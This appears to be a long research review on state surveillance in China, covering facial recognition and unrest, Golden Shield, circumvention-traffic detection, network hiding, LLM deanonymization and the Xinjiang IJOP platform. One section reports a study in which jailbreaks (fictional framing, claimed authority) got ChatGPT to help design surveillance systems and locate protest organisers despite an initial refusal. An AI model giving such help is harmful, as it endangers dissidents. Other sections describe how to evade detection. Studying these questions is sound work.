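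The unrest data come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It recorded 9,267 relevant events in China between 2014 and 2020, including demands and threats as well as protests. In an average quarter, a prefecture had 0.6 protests, 0.7 demands (such as for material aid or a change of policy) and 1.1 threats (such as of a boycott), so about 75% of the events were not protests.

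To measure purchases, Beraja and colleagues searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched the suppliers to a list of 7,837 companies that work on facial recognition. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and most clearly just after it, which suggests that police were reacting to events. But something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the spending.

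Researchers can use weather to get around this problem, because people are less likely to gather in a thunderstorm and a storm has no obvious connection with a police department's technology budget. Beraja and colleagues started with 18 weather variables, such as rain, wind and visibility, and considered combinations of them. They also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, because good weather doesn't lead people to protest unless they have a reason to. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The most important was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

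Using predicted unrest as an instrumental variable gave a larger estimate of about 0.35 to 0.38, but this figure depends partly on how the procedure randomly splits the data. Over 100 random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the simple comparison. The conclusion that unrest leads to purchases is well supported, but the larger estimate probably exaggerates the effect.

Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, departments recruited fewer officers and put a larger share of the recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. The software seems to have replaced some street work while creating more work for analysts.

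### Facial recognition and protest weather

Whether the software works is a harder question. Police buy it where there has been unrest, and unrest in one quarter tends to continue into the next, so a simple comparison of prefectures would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether it weakens the effect of conditions that normally bring people out. In simplified form, their model is

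*unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × AI × weather*

with further terms for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country. "AI" is the amount of facial recognition that local police had bought by the previous quarter. "Weather" is the amount of unrest that the selected weather combinations predict. If the software suppresses unrest when conditions favour it, *c* should be negative.

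In the basic version of the model, *b* is about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23, so one standard deviation more facial recognition reduces the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. The table applies these estimates to prefectures with different amounts of the software. It gives unrest in standard deviations from the average, and "favourable" means weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest than usual.

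| Police facial recognition | Unrest in average weather | Unrest in favourable weather |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | +0.92 |
| One standard deviation more | −0.01 | +0.68 |
| Two standard deviations more | −0.02 | +0.45 |

The basic estimate of *c* narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The estimate is slightly larger, and significant at the 5% level, with controls for population alone or for population, economic output and government revenue together. These results are moderately good evidence that there is an effect, but its size remains poorly established.

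In average weather, facial recognition makes almost no difference to unrest. In unfavourable weather, the model predicts slightly more unrest where police have more of the software, though Beraja and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant. Facial recognition seems to have reduced the peaks of unrest, but the estimates do not show that it reduced the total. It may still have done so, since police bought the software for places prone to unrest, which would hide part of any reduction.

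The effect was larger where police had also bought cameras. Beraja and colleagues report that one standard deviation more of the two together halves the effect of favourable weather, though their basic coefficients imply a cut of about 60%. But prefectures with more of both had more unrest in average weather, presumably because police had equipped the most troubled places. On these estimates, predicted unrest is lower in such prefectures only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable than average.

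Cameras alone had no detectable effect. This makes sense if the software works mainly by helping police to put names to faces.

Prefectures that buy facial recognition may simply be richer or better governed. To check, Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, by repeating the analysis with facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and banks. The estimate of *c* was −0.04 and not significant. This is reassuring, but the gap of 0.18 between this estimate and the one for police purchases is uncertain, because the police estimate alone has a standard error of 0.12.

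Other checks also supported this interpretation. The effect of weather did not depend on past unrest or on the promotion prospects of local leaders, who might have had career reasons to suppress protest by other means. Controlling for police recruitment left the estimate almost unchanged. These checks cannot rule out every other measure that police adopted along with the software, such as new patrol routes or a quicker response to crowds.

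The design also limits the estimate to unrest that small changes in circumstances, such as bad weather, can start or stop. Weather matters most to undecided people, such as a docker who would join a crowd on a dry evening but not in a storm. Organisers who have spent months preparing a strike are unlikely to cancel it because of thunder. A government could suppress much of the unrest that the estimate describes without finding any organising committee.

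Beraja and colleagues found that the purchases also strengthened the industry. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of nearly half. Some were for commercial customers. These companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract, in places with similar unrest, came from another part of government.

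"AI-tocracy" describes a cycle in which unrest leads the government to buy software, those purchases pay for better software, and the better software strengthens the government. It does not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. The contracts ended in 2019, before police could use language models to read messages in bulk, so the results provide little evidence about the tools that would help most with interpretation.

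### Arrests, clinics and cotton

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines what governments do with the information they collect. In Xu's theory, radicals are willing to organise protests, while moderates are discontented but easier to win over. A ruler can arrest the radicals, or pay for pensions, schools and clinics so that the moderates will not join them. The ruler needs information about individuals to make arrests, but not to provide public services, which everyone receives.

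A hypothetical example shows how the choice depends on information. Suppose a port has 100 discontented dockers, six of whom are radicals. Each arrest costs the government 20,000 yuan, and a clinic that would satisfy the moderates costs 1 million. If the police cannot tell the dockers apart, they must arrest all 100 to be sure of getting the six. That costs 2 million yuan, so the clinic is cheaper. If surveillance improves their precision so that half the people they arrest are radicals, they need only 12 arrests, which cost 240,000 yuan. Arrests are cheaper than the clinic once more than 12% of the people arrested are radicals.

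Surveillance could harm even people the police never arrest, because the government no longer needs to win their support with public services such as clinics. Xu limits the theory to fairly stable dictatorships that cannot rely on large natural resource revenues to buy support.

Xu tested this using the gradual introduction of the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. The next phase added street cameras, starting in about 660 pilot counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012.

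Xu compared changes in places that had completed a system with changes in places that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. After the first phase, counties with completed systems increased spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6% more than others did. Another method, which accounts for the previous year's spending, gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

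Xu's method of identifying completed systems is a weakness. About 40 prefectures received an award from the Ministry of Public Security in 2006 for their work on the project, and Xu took the award as a sign that they had finished on time. But the police departments that won may also have been unusually ambitious, and might have increased their budgets anyway.

Xu used the camera pilots to study arrests, counting 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 in lists compiled by human rights organisations. Counties with the new cameras had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. That is a large increase on the average of 0.13, but it is only about one additional prisoner per county every ten years. When Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where political arrests are most common, the estimates ranged from 0.04 to 0.11.

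An increase in arrests is consistent with surveillance helping police find opponents. But the Golden Shield also made it easier to follow people whom police had already blacklisted, and most of the detentions concerned speech, association or spreading information, which people often do in public. The data do not show how many prisoners were previously unknown to police.

Steinert found that East German counties with more informers had fewer political prisoners, which seems to conflict with Xu's result. Both findings fit Steinert's theory if Chinese counties, unlike East Germany, would otherwise have left alone the suspects they were unsure about.

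By 2017 the difference in prisoner numbers had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide, but has no data to test either idea. Alternatively, the other counties may have installed their own cameras by then, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the system to them.

The evidence on public services is mixed. After the first phase, security spending rose by about 29 million yuan more in counties with completed systems than elsewhere, while welfare spending rose by about 31 million less and agricultural spending by about 10 million less. There was no clear effect on education spending. The shortfall in services was larger than the extra spending on security, so money did not simply move from one to the other.

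Xu found that counties in the camera pilots had 2.4% fewer hospital beds and produced 5 to 12% less grain, oil crops and cotton than other counties, but found no clear difference in welfare centres or pupil numbers. Xu uses crop output as a sign of government investment in farming, but the link is indirect. A county losing farmland to housing, for example, might both attract a camera project and grow less cotton. The spending figures are better evidence that surveillance makes governments less generous.

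### Ten missing strikes

Suppose a hundred ports acquire facial recognition, and the number of strikes in the news falls from 40 a year to 30. The count alone cannot show why it fell. The table lists four possible explanations and some evidence that might distinguish them.

| What happened | What other records might show |
|---|---|
| Police detected the organisers in advance | More arrests before strikes, including of people without a police file |
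| Dockers expected the cameras to recognise them and stayed at work | Few additional arrests, but more fear in private interviews |
| The strikes took place, but censors kept them out of the news | Stoppages in shipping data or reports from abroad |
| Dockers resisted less visibly, for example by working slowly | Lower output and more broken equipment |

Several of these could happen together, but they have different implications for a ruler. Detection removes organisers, at least for a while, whereas dockers who are only afraid could still join a later strike. Anastasopoulos and Lian urge supporters of democracy to challenge what they call the "panopticon bluff". Some of the calm that Beraja and colleagues measured could depend on such a bluff.

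To address possible censorship, Beraja and colleagues cite research suggesting that Chinese censors generally leave local unrest alone. They also found similar totals in reports from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, and similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. But similar national totals would not show whether local reporting became less complete in the prefectures that bought the most facial recognition.

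A shift to less visible resistance is even harder to rule out, because none of these researchers counted secret meetings, sabotage or work slowdowns. The protest data that Frantz and colleagues used include only gatherings of at least 50 people, so a movement that replaced one march of 500 with twenty gatherings of 25 would disappear from the data even though the same number of people took part.

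Surveillance could also both raise and lower the number of protests, since in Nandong's model it can help citizens coordinate as well as frighten them. If fear prevented ten strikes and better coordination led to ten others, a researcher would find no effect.

These studies also do not test whether attempts to evade surveillance expose the people who make them, because none of the studies records who wore a mask, used encryption or left a phone at home. Facial recognition could reduce the number of strikes even if every organiser who tried to hide from it succeeded, as long as enough of their followers were afraid to be seen.

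Researchers could compare political arrests with unrest in the same prefectures, because Xu's prisoner records and the unrest data of Beraja and colleagues overlap from 2014 to 2017. If prefectures that bought facial recognition had more political arrests shortly before unrest declined, detection would be a more likely explanation for the decline. A decline without additional arrests would make deterrence more likely, although quiet warnings that were never reported to a human rights organisation would produce the same pattern. The most informative detail would be how each prisoner first came to the attention of the police.

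## Technical experiments on detecting hidden traffic, networks and identities

In a technical experiment, researchers disguise some of the data themselves, so they can count how often software misses a disguise or flags something innocent. Protest records don't allow this count because they don't show who tried to hide. But many experiments make the software's task easier than it would be in a city. They may use a balanced sample, in which half the items are disguised, or a closed set, in which the right answer is always among the candidates.

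### Imitations of ordinary traffic

People who want to reach blocked websites often use Tor or a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through an encrypted connection to another server. Censors try to recognise this traffic so they can block it, and police could use the same methods to list the people who produce it. Developers respond by disguising the traffic.

Several early tools made forbidden traffic look like something a government would be reluctant to block, such as a Skype call. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013), examined three of them and found that even someone who controlled a single Wi-Fi access point could recognise one disguised session. Two copied the packet sizes of a Skype video call but left out a control connection that always accompanies a real call. One of these two could also imitate a web server, but its imitation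 did not behave like any known web server.

Such mistakes can expose users even if very few people use the tool, because hardly any innocent traffic contains the same mistakes. Suppose that ten of a million apparent Skype calls are disguised traffic, and that a mistake appears in all ten but in only one genuine call in a million. A search for that mistake would find the ten disguised calls and about one genuine call.

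Developers who imitate another program's traffic have to copy everything an observer can see, including how one particular version of that program reacts to errors, whereas a censor needs to find only a few discrepancies. Houmansadr and colleagues therefore considered imitation fundamentally flawed and saw more promise in running the genuine program and carrying hidden data inside it. The docker who sends his phone to the pub with a cousin has a similar problem, because the phone is in the right place but his wife's messages go unanswered.

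### Blocking whatever looks random

Other tools encrypt every byte, so their traffic resembles random data and matches no known program. In November 2021 China's national firewall began to block this traffic in real time. Wu, Sippe and colleagues sent test data through the firewall and inferred its rules from what it blocked (*How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, 2023). The firewall let through connections that began like a common program's traffic or contained enough readable text, and blocked others without looking for particular tools.

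To estimate how often the same rules would block ordinary traffic, the researchers applied them to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected almost nobody to be evading censorship. The rules would have blocked about 0.6% of the connections. If one connection in 10,000 came from a circumvention tool, rules with this error rate would block about 60 ordinary connections for each disguised one.

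The firewall limited this damage by applying the rules only to certain data centres, which left 98% of the tested internet addresses unaffected, and by blocking only about 26% of suspicious connections to the rest. Blocking a random quarter spares many innocent connections but does not improve precision, because it spares the same share of disguised ones. Concentrating on data centres can improve precision, since companies there rent out the kind of server that circumvention tools use. The 26% limit does little for frequent users, because someone who makes ten suspicious connections has a 95% chance of losing at least one.

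The blocking began two days before a major Communist Party meeting. According to slides on the study by GFW Report, a group that monitors the firewall, it ended on 15 March 2023, two days after the meeting at which Xi Jinping began another term as president. It lasted sixteen months, too long to be a brief tightening, though the dates might suggest that the government accepts more false positives at sensitive moments. The blocking was also easy to defeat. Wu and colleagues shared their findings with the developers of several tools, who made changes that helped millions of users bypass it and reportedly still worked in February 2023.

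Error rates like these are more workable for blocking than for policing. An innocent person whose connection fails can try again later, but police who had to visit 60 innocent people for each user of a forbidden tool would soon not have enough officers. Even that user might have no political purpose and only be watching foreign football.

### From a balanced sample to a real network

Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, measured how much balanced samples, with equal numbers of disguised and ordinary connections, overstate a detector's precision (the share of flagged connections that are actually disguised). They recorded about 54 million ordinary connections on a university's Wi-Fi network over two weeks and added disguised Tor connections of their own. An established method found 98% of the connections that used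 one common disguise and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. Its precision was 97% in a balanced sample, but only 3% when there were 1,000 ordinary connections for each disguised one.

A neural network reduced the false positive rate to about 0.3%, but at the same base rate its precision would still be only about 26%. The researchers also tuned the older software by hand to look for the disguise's exact characteristics. This greatly reduced false alarms, but the software then found only 47% of the disguised connections, and none after a modest change to the disguise.

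Judging each server by its whole history worked much better than judging each connection separately. People who need to conceal their use of Tor often connect through unlisted servers called bridges, which can stay in place for a long time. Traffic to a bridge looks suspicious nearly every time, while traffic to an ordinary server only occasionally does. After observing at most 38 connections to each server, the software identified every server used for circumvention and wrongly flagged none.

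This works only if false alarms rarely recur at the same server. An ordinary server whose traffic always resembled Tor would be wrongly flagged every time. One campus may have had no such server, but a national network probably has some. The researchers also ran all fifteen bridges themselves and used them only to load popular websites, so bridges with more varied users might be harder to recognise.

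A censor that has identified a bridge can list every address that connects to it. If the six dockers shared a private bridge that nobody else used, that list would contain the whole committee. Snowflake, another Tor tool, avoids permanent bridges by relying on volunteers' web browsers, which come and go. But the neural network recognised Snowflake's main data connections more reliably than any of its other targets.

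Censors can also test a suspicious server by sending it messages and seeing how it responds. *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2022) combined this with passive monitoring at an internet provider with a million users. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes circumvention software, the system found 86% of ordinary VPN connections and 73% of disguised ones, and wrongly flagged at most 0.0039% of other traffic. If there were one disguised VPN connection for every 1,000 other connections, about 95% of those flagged would be disguised VPN connections. This is strong evidence that software can find people who hide their use of a VPN, but not that those people are organising anything.

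### What six dockers lose by cutting links

A clandestine group must also decide who talks to whom. More links let members coordinate faster, but each link creates another record the police could find. The table compares five ways the six dockers could pass messages. A step is one conversation or message. The last column shows how many dockers could still reach one another if the police arrested the man whose loss would do the most damage.

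| Arrangement | Links | Average steps between two dockers | Most contacts of any docker | Largest group left after an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 15 | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| All messages go through the oldest docker | 5 | 1.7 | 5 | 1 |
| The oldest docker talks to two deputies, who talk to two men and one man | 5 | 2.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ring | 6 | 1.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Chain | 5 | 2.3 | 2 | 3 |

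If all six committee members talk to each other, news reaches everyone in one step, but the records of any one phone expose the whole committee. If they talk in a chain, one phone exposes at most two other people, but a message takes five steps to get from one end to the other. If each step has a 90% chance of passing the message on correctly, it arrives intact 59% of the time.

The ring looks like a good compromise, since it survives any single arrest and no message needs more than three steps, but two arrests can split it. Men who each know only two of the others would also struggle to agree on a strike date, notice an informer among them, or respond if the employer changed the shifts at short notice.

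Deputies can also disguise a leader. If all messages go through the oldest docker, software that ranks people by their number of contacts will identify him as the leader. If he uses deputies, he has two contacts and one deputy has three, so the software will pick that deputy instead. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) studied how people can mislead such rankings without losing influence. It found that changing only a few links could disguise Mohamed Atta's leading position in the network behind the September 11 attacks.

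Investigators had already established who belonged to Atta's network, so the software only had to identify who led it. Police looking for the dockers would first have to find six people among 600,000, with some of their meetings missing from the records. But the test may also favour the person hiding, because police with stored phone records could compare the network before and after he changed it. They might notice that the oldest docker rang five colleagues every week until March and then stopped ringing three of them.

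A later paper, *Hide and Seek* (Mittal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2021), presents a method for choosing a few links to change in order to hide a whole group from software that divides a network into communities. *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* (2023) instead hides one person's membership of a community, and acknowledges that its method ignores side effects on everyone else. These side effects could be serious for the dockers, because if the oldest man hides behind a deputy, the police may arrest the deputy.

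### Unmasking pseudonymous accounts

The work it takes to unmask people who write online under a false name has long protected them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models remove this protection. Their system summarises what someone's posts reveal about them, searches for similar people and compares the most promising candidates. It makes no guess if its confidence is too low.

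In one test, researchers searched for the owners of 987 profiles on the professional networking site LinkedIn among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They first removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. When set so that 99% of its guesses were correct, their system, which used language models, found 45% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method without language models. In a separate test, an AI agent that could search the web correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

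These people were probably easier to identify than most. All of them had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. In the LinkedIn test, the right account was also always among the candidates. The system matched a much smaller share of people when it had only their opinions about films to link their posts in different sections of Reddit, a discussion site. It matched 2.8% of them at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

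The system's success rate fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it found 68% of the LinkedIn users among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The researchers estimate that it would find about 45% among a million.

The researchers also estimate that a version of the system could find about 9% of the people who have a match, at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 has a match. This estimate is fragile because they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. To reach 90% precision, the system could wrongly match no more than about one in a million such accounts, and a test of 5,000 is too small to show that mistakes are that rare. The system made no mistakes on those accounts, but a single one would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%.

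The tests are a fairly realistic warning of what police could do when they already have a suspicious account and want a name. A government could also try to identify everyone who criticises it online, and at the study's prices, 100,000 attempts would cost at most $400,000. But the dockers write nothing about their strike online, so the system would have nothing to match.

### Linking phones by their movements

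Movements can also link a disguised identity to a known one. Lermen and colleagues cite a finding by De Montjoye and colleagues that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in mobile phone datasets. If a docker carries a secret phone between his home and the docks, it will soon record more than four points, and the police can look for an everyday phone that has been in the same places.

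The police can put a name to a record they have singled out only if they have a second set of records that includes the same person under his real name. The phone companies in the dockers' city could supply such a set. The 95% figure covers only people in the data, so it does not apply to a docker who leaves his phone at home. A search for phones that travel together would also match couples who share a car.

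### Masked faces

*Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (2026) tested face recognition software on 100,000 pairs of masked faces, with the threshold set to wrongly accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people. A general model was 81% accurate, and models trained for masked faces reached 89 to 90%. A mask therefore offers limited protection against police who only need to compare a photograph with a few suspects.

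It offers more protection against a search of a whole population. If a camera photographs a masked docker and the police compare his face with the oldest docker's 200 contacts, they have about a 2% chance of a false match at this threshold. If they compare it with the 600,000 faces in the identity-card register, they should expect about 60 false matches. They could rank these by similarity, or use a stricter threshold that accepts only one in a million wrong pairs, which would bring the expected number below one. A stricter threshold also misses more true matches.

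Tests of face recognition software can badly underestimate how many true matches it misses. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of testing software on people whose faces were also in its training data. In the main test, nearly nine-tenths of the people appeared to be in the training data. Removing them increased the share of true matches that the software missed by a factor of 3.6 when the threshold accepted one in 10,000 wrong pairs, and 13.9 when it accepted one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

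The software learns in training to tell apart the people it is shown, so it rarely confuses them, even when they look alike. When the same people appear in the test, testers can set a lower threshold and find more true matches without getting many false ones. Most people in a police register would be new to the software, so the police would need a higher threshold and would miss more of the people they wanted.

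The main test was an extreme case, and the distortion may be smaller in IJB-C, a widely used benchmark. Dai and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the people in IJB-C also appear in one large training dataset. But they found that IJB-C contains too few independent comparisons to measure a false match rate of one in a million, which is roughly the rate that a search of the dockers' city would require.

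### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

Language models can also help people build surveillance systems. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) gave ChatGPT 110 prompts in seven categories and judged by hand whether each response contained substantive help. Half the prompts were direct requests, and the rest were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting the request as fiction or claiming official authority.

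| Category | Example of what the prompts covered | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | Camera networks and biometric checkpoints | 12 of 15 |
| Individual targeting | Profiling or locating a person | 12 of 17 |
| Surveillance code | Face matching and monitoring of messages | 11 of 17 |
| Disinformation and censorship | Fabricated news and influence campaigns | 8 of 18 |
| Privacy inference | Guessing health or political beliefs | 11 of 16 |
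| Autonomous surveillance | Automatic scoring and alerts | 8 of 15 |
| Cross-cutting | Systems that combine several of these | 11 of 12 |

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 direct prompts and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. When Hussain and Vincent repeated the 22 unsuccessful direct prompts with a short jailbreak text in front, eight succeeded. Answering one direct request about suppressing protests, ChatGPT said it could not help identify dissidents, then described how a system could combine camera footage, phone metadata and social media to find organisers.

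Another direct request produced a program to record a Telegram group's messages and rank its ten most influential accounts by their position in the network. Waniek and colleagues showed that a leader can distort rankings of this kind by changing a few links, so an officer who relied on the program might arrest the wrong person.

The results do not show how often ChatGPT would help with surveillance requests in general. Hussain and Vincent refined the prompts after seeing what worked in a pilot, and some prompts could have ordinary purposes, such as a request to plan a camera network. They ran the prompts on the public website between March and May 2026 and could not tell which version of the model had answered.

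The study also assessed only the content of the responses, not how accurately the resulting systems would find people. A police force with few programmers might build a face-matching system much sooner with ChatGPT's help, but it would still get 60 false matches each time it searched the whole city for a masked docker.

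## Police software and court cases that treat concealment as suspicious

Experiments measure how well software recognises a disguise, but not what officials do next. Officials can use an attempt to avoid observation in three ways. They may treat it as a reason to investigate someone. For example, a detective who notices that a docker's phone goes offline every Tuesday evening might ask the neighbours about him. They may also treat it as a reason to detain him until he explains why the phone was off. Or a court may accept the switched-off phone as proof that he belongs to an illegal strike committee and convict him.

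Detaining someone requires stronger evidence than reviewing their file, and convicting them requires stronger evidence still. Suppose one resident of a city in 100,000 is an organiser, and organisers are 90 times as likely as other residents to take a certain precaution. The odds that someone who takes it is an organiser are then only about 1 to 1,100. That might justify a brief look at the person's file, but it would hardly justify holding them overnight. Officials in Xinjiang have nevertheless detained people for having an app the authorities considered suspicious, and Turkish courts have sent people to prison on similar grounds.

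### The Xinjiang police app

From late 2016 the Chinese government held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps in Xinjiang, in the far west of China. Officials chose many of them with the help of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a computer system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, identity cards, petrol stations and electricity meters. It sends names to an app on the phones of police and village officials. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) analyses that app. Human Rights Watch, a rights organisation based in New York, obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and enlisted Cure53, a Berlin security company, to work out from the code what tasks the app assigned to officials.

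The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers. They therefore documented the app's instructions to officials about what to treat as suspicious, but not how many people the system flagged or how the central computers selected them.

One menu in the police software lists 36 types of person for special attention. Many concern religion, family or travel, such as people who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" or went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. By a generous count, nine describe people who might be hiding something. These include people who have given up smartphones, people who avoid their neighbours and seldom use the front door, and people who went "off-grid" without telling the officials who visited their home. Others did not disclose that they had a passport, or used someone else's phone, car or identity card.

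Almost any precaution the six dockers could have taken was on this list. A docker who left his phone at home might count as off-grid, and one who bought a phone in his cousin's name would count as a mismatch. The list also had a category specifically for people who gave up their smartphones altogether.

The app also asked officials to record whether people used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools. Most are VPNs or foreign messengers such as WhatsApp and Telegram, but the list also includes iMessage, which comes with every iPhone. Human Rights Watch describes a traveller whose phone had WhatsApp on it when police checked it. He told them that new phones in the country where he lived came with the app. They asked for a receipt, which his wife sent. Shortly afterwards, the authorities took him to a camp.

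Much of the system appeared to work by simple rules rather than sophisticated AI. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the app prompts an official to investigate. This rule flags everyone who buys petrol for a borrowed car, even if few of them are organisers. The designers evidently expected innocent explanations, since the app gives officials lists of them to choose from.

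| What the system notices | Some explanations an official can select |
|---|---|
| An identity card has gone "off-grid" | Work, school, a tour, hospital, criminal detention, political education |
| A vehicle has gone "off-grid" | Repairs, disuse, a loan or a sale |
| The driver is not the registered owner | A loan from friends or family, business use, an unfinished sale |
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | New appliances, renovation, farming |

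The first list implies that the platform could send an official to find out why someone had disappeared even if other officials had locked that person up. Human Rights Watch also noticed that "left Xinjiang" was one of the choices. If the platform had been connected to police systems elsewhere in China, it should already have had this information.

### From a flag to a camp

When the platform flags someone, it sends an official an "investigative mission". The official questions the person or their relatives, fills in a form about the person's family, bank account, car and apps, and decides whether the police should investigate further. At this stage the flag only prompts an inquiry, but at a checkpoint the app can give officers instructions to collect information from a person it recognises, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. The platform also generates lists of people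 for officials to evaluate for detention.

Leaked internal bulletins from June 2017 show that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four southern prefectures in one week, according to a translation published by the Tunisian news site Inkyfada (2019). (The figures for the four prefectures add up to 200 more.) Officials criminally detained 706 of them and sent 15,683 to "education and training". About two-thirds of the people flagged were therefore confined within a short time, but only 3% were held as criminal suspects.

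Another bulletin shows the police searching directly for a possible form of evasion. Inkyfada's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) lists at least 4,122 people under "disconnect" clues, each of whom had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times in less than two years. People who keep changing phone numbers to avoid the police would fit this pattern, but so would people who keep switching to cheaper contracts.

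A third bulletin concerned Zapya, an app that lets phones exchange files directly. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists found in the bulletin that more than 1.8 million Uyghurs in Xinjiang used the app, about one in seven of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims. Even if every organiser had used Zapya, the likelihood ratio for using it could not have been much above seven, so the police needed something else to narrow the list. Business Insider's *China used a file-sharing app to round up 40,000 Uighur Muslims* (2019) reports that they selected 40,557 users, all of whom the authorities had linked to banned content.

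The headline goes further than the order, which told officials to investigate these people "one by one". But the order also told officials to send people to "concentrated training" if they could not eliminate their suspicion. This reverses the burden of proof, because in Xinjiang an official's remaining doubt was a reason to detain someone. Innocent people may be unable to remove that doubt, just as an innocent docker cannot show that he is not planning a strike.

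Officers had little encouragement to question the lists. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, recalled that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" (Kang, 2025, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, Associated Press). But leaked emails show that engineers at Landasoft, a company that supplied the software, hurried to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people in the high-risk category. A former police officer who compared camera matches with identity cards found that the cameras often identified the wrong person.

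Abliz also said that the authorities would rather seize thousands of innocent people than miss one criminal. This is close to what Steinert calls a power-maximising regime, and it makes the calibration dilemma much less of a constraint. Five former officers and administrators told Kang about arrest quotas, as did a teacher whom officials had put in charge of her building. An official with a quota needs names, and can take them from a list of people who switch off their phones, whether or not switching off a phone has anything to do with resistance.

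In 2017, a gap in a phone's movements could lead to its owner being sent to a camp. By 2019, the human checks had become almost meaningless for the opposite reason. One official told Human Rights Watch (2020) that colleagues now marked hardly anyone as suspicious. When the system lost track of a villager, they would visit and suggest an answer by asking whether he had been working in his fields for the past few days. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

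### The Aksu list

The Aksu list, a leaked spreadsheet from late 2018, comes closer to showing why officials detained people than app code, which shows what they were supposed to find suspicious. It names more than 2,000 detainees from one part of Aksu prefecture, with the date of each detention and usually a sentence or two on the reason. Radio Free Asia obtained the list from an anonymous source and passed it to Human Rights Watch, which showed it to Uyghurs abroad. They recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Human Rights Watch also rang a foreign number in one entry, and the detainee's sister answered.

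Several of the recorded reasons for detention are forms of evasion. Officials detained people for going off-grid, for example by "switching off their phone repeatedly", and for using a phone number or identity card in someone else's name. They also detained people for using Skype, VPNs and other software they called "minority", meaning that few people use it. Users of such software have a small anonymity set, which makes them easier to single out.

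Human Rights Watch does not say how many people officials detained for each of these reasons. Most flags were for relationships, communications, or travelling or staying with someone already under suspicion. One flagged woman had received four calls from her sister abroad. Evasion was therefore one of many grounds, and the platform seems to have relied more on whom people knew. Officials with quotas may also have written down whatever reason was most convenient.

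The entries contain little sign of organised resistance. About 10% of the detainees, just over 200 people, were held for "terrorism" or "extremism", but the authorities did not allege that any of them had committed, plotted or supported violence. Roughly four in five of this group were listed because of a relative. Other entries concern a man who had not paid rent on his land, people born after 1980 whom officials considered untrustworthy, and a man about whom officials still had doubts.

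Human Rights Watch mentions no secret meetings or plans in its account of the reasons. If the search had found many organisers, at least some entries would presumably have been about such things. Some of these people might still have been organising something that officials did not record.

### The platform since 2025

Most of the camps have closed, but prisons and detention centres remain open and the surveillance has grown, according to WBUR (2026), an American public radio station. Grose argues in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation* that long prison sentences have replaced short-term internment. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) cites official figures for more than 578,000 prosecutions in the region between 2017 and 2022. Unlike internment, a prison sentence requires at least a formal finding of guilt, though Human Rights Watch describes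 the trials as perfunctory and closed.

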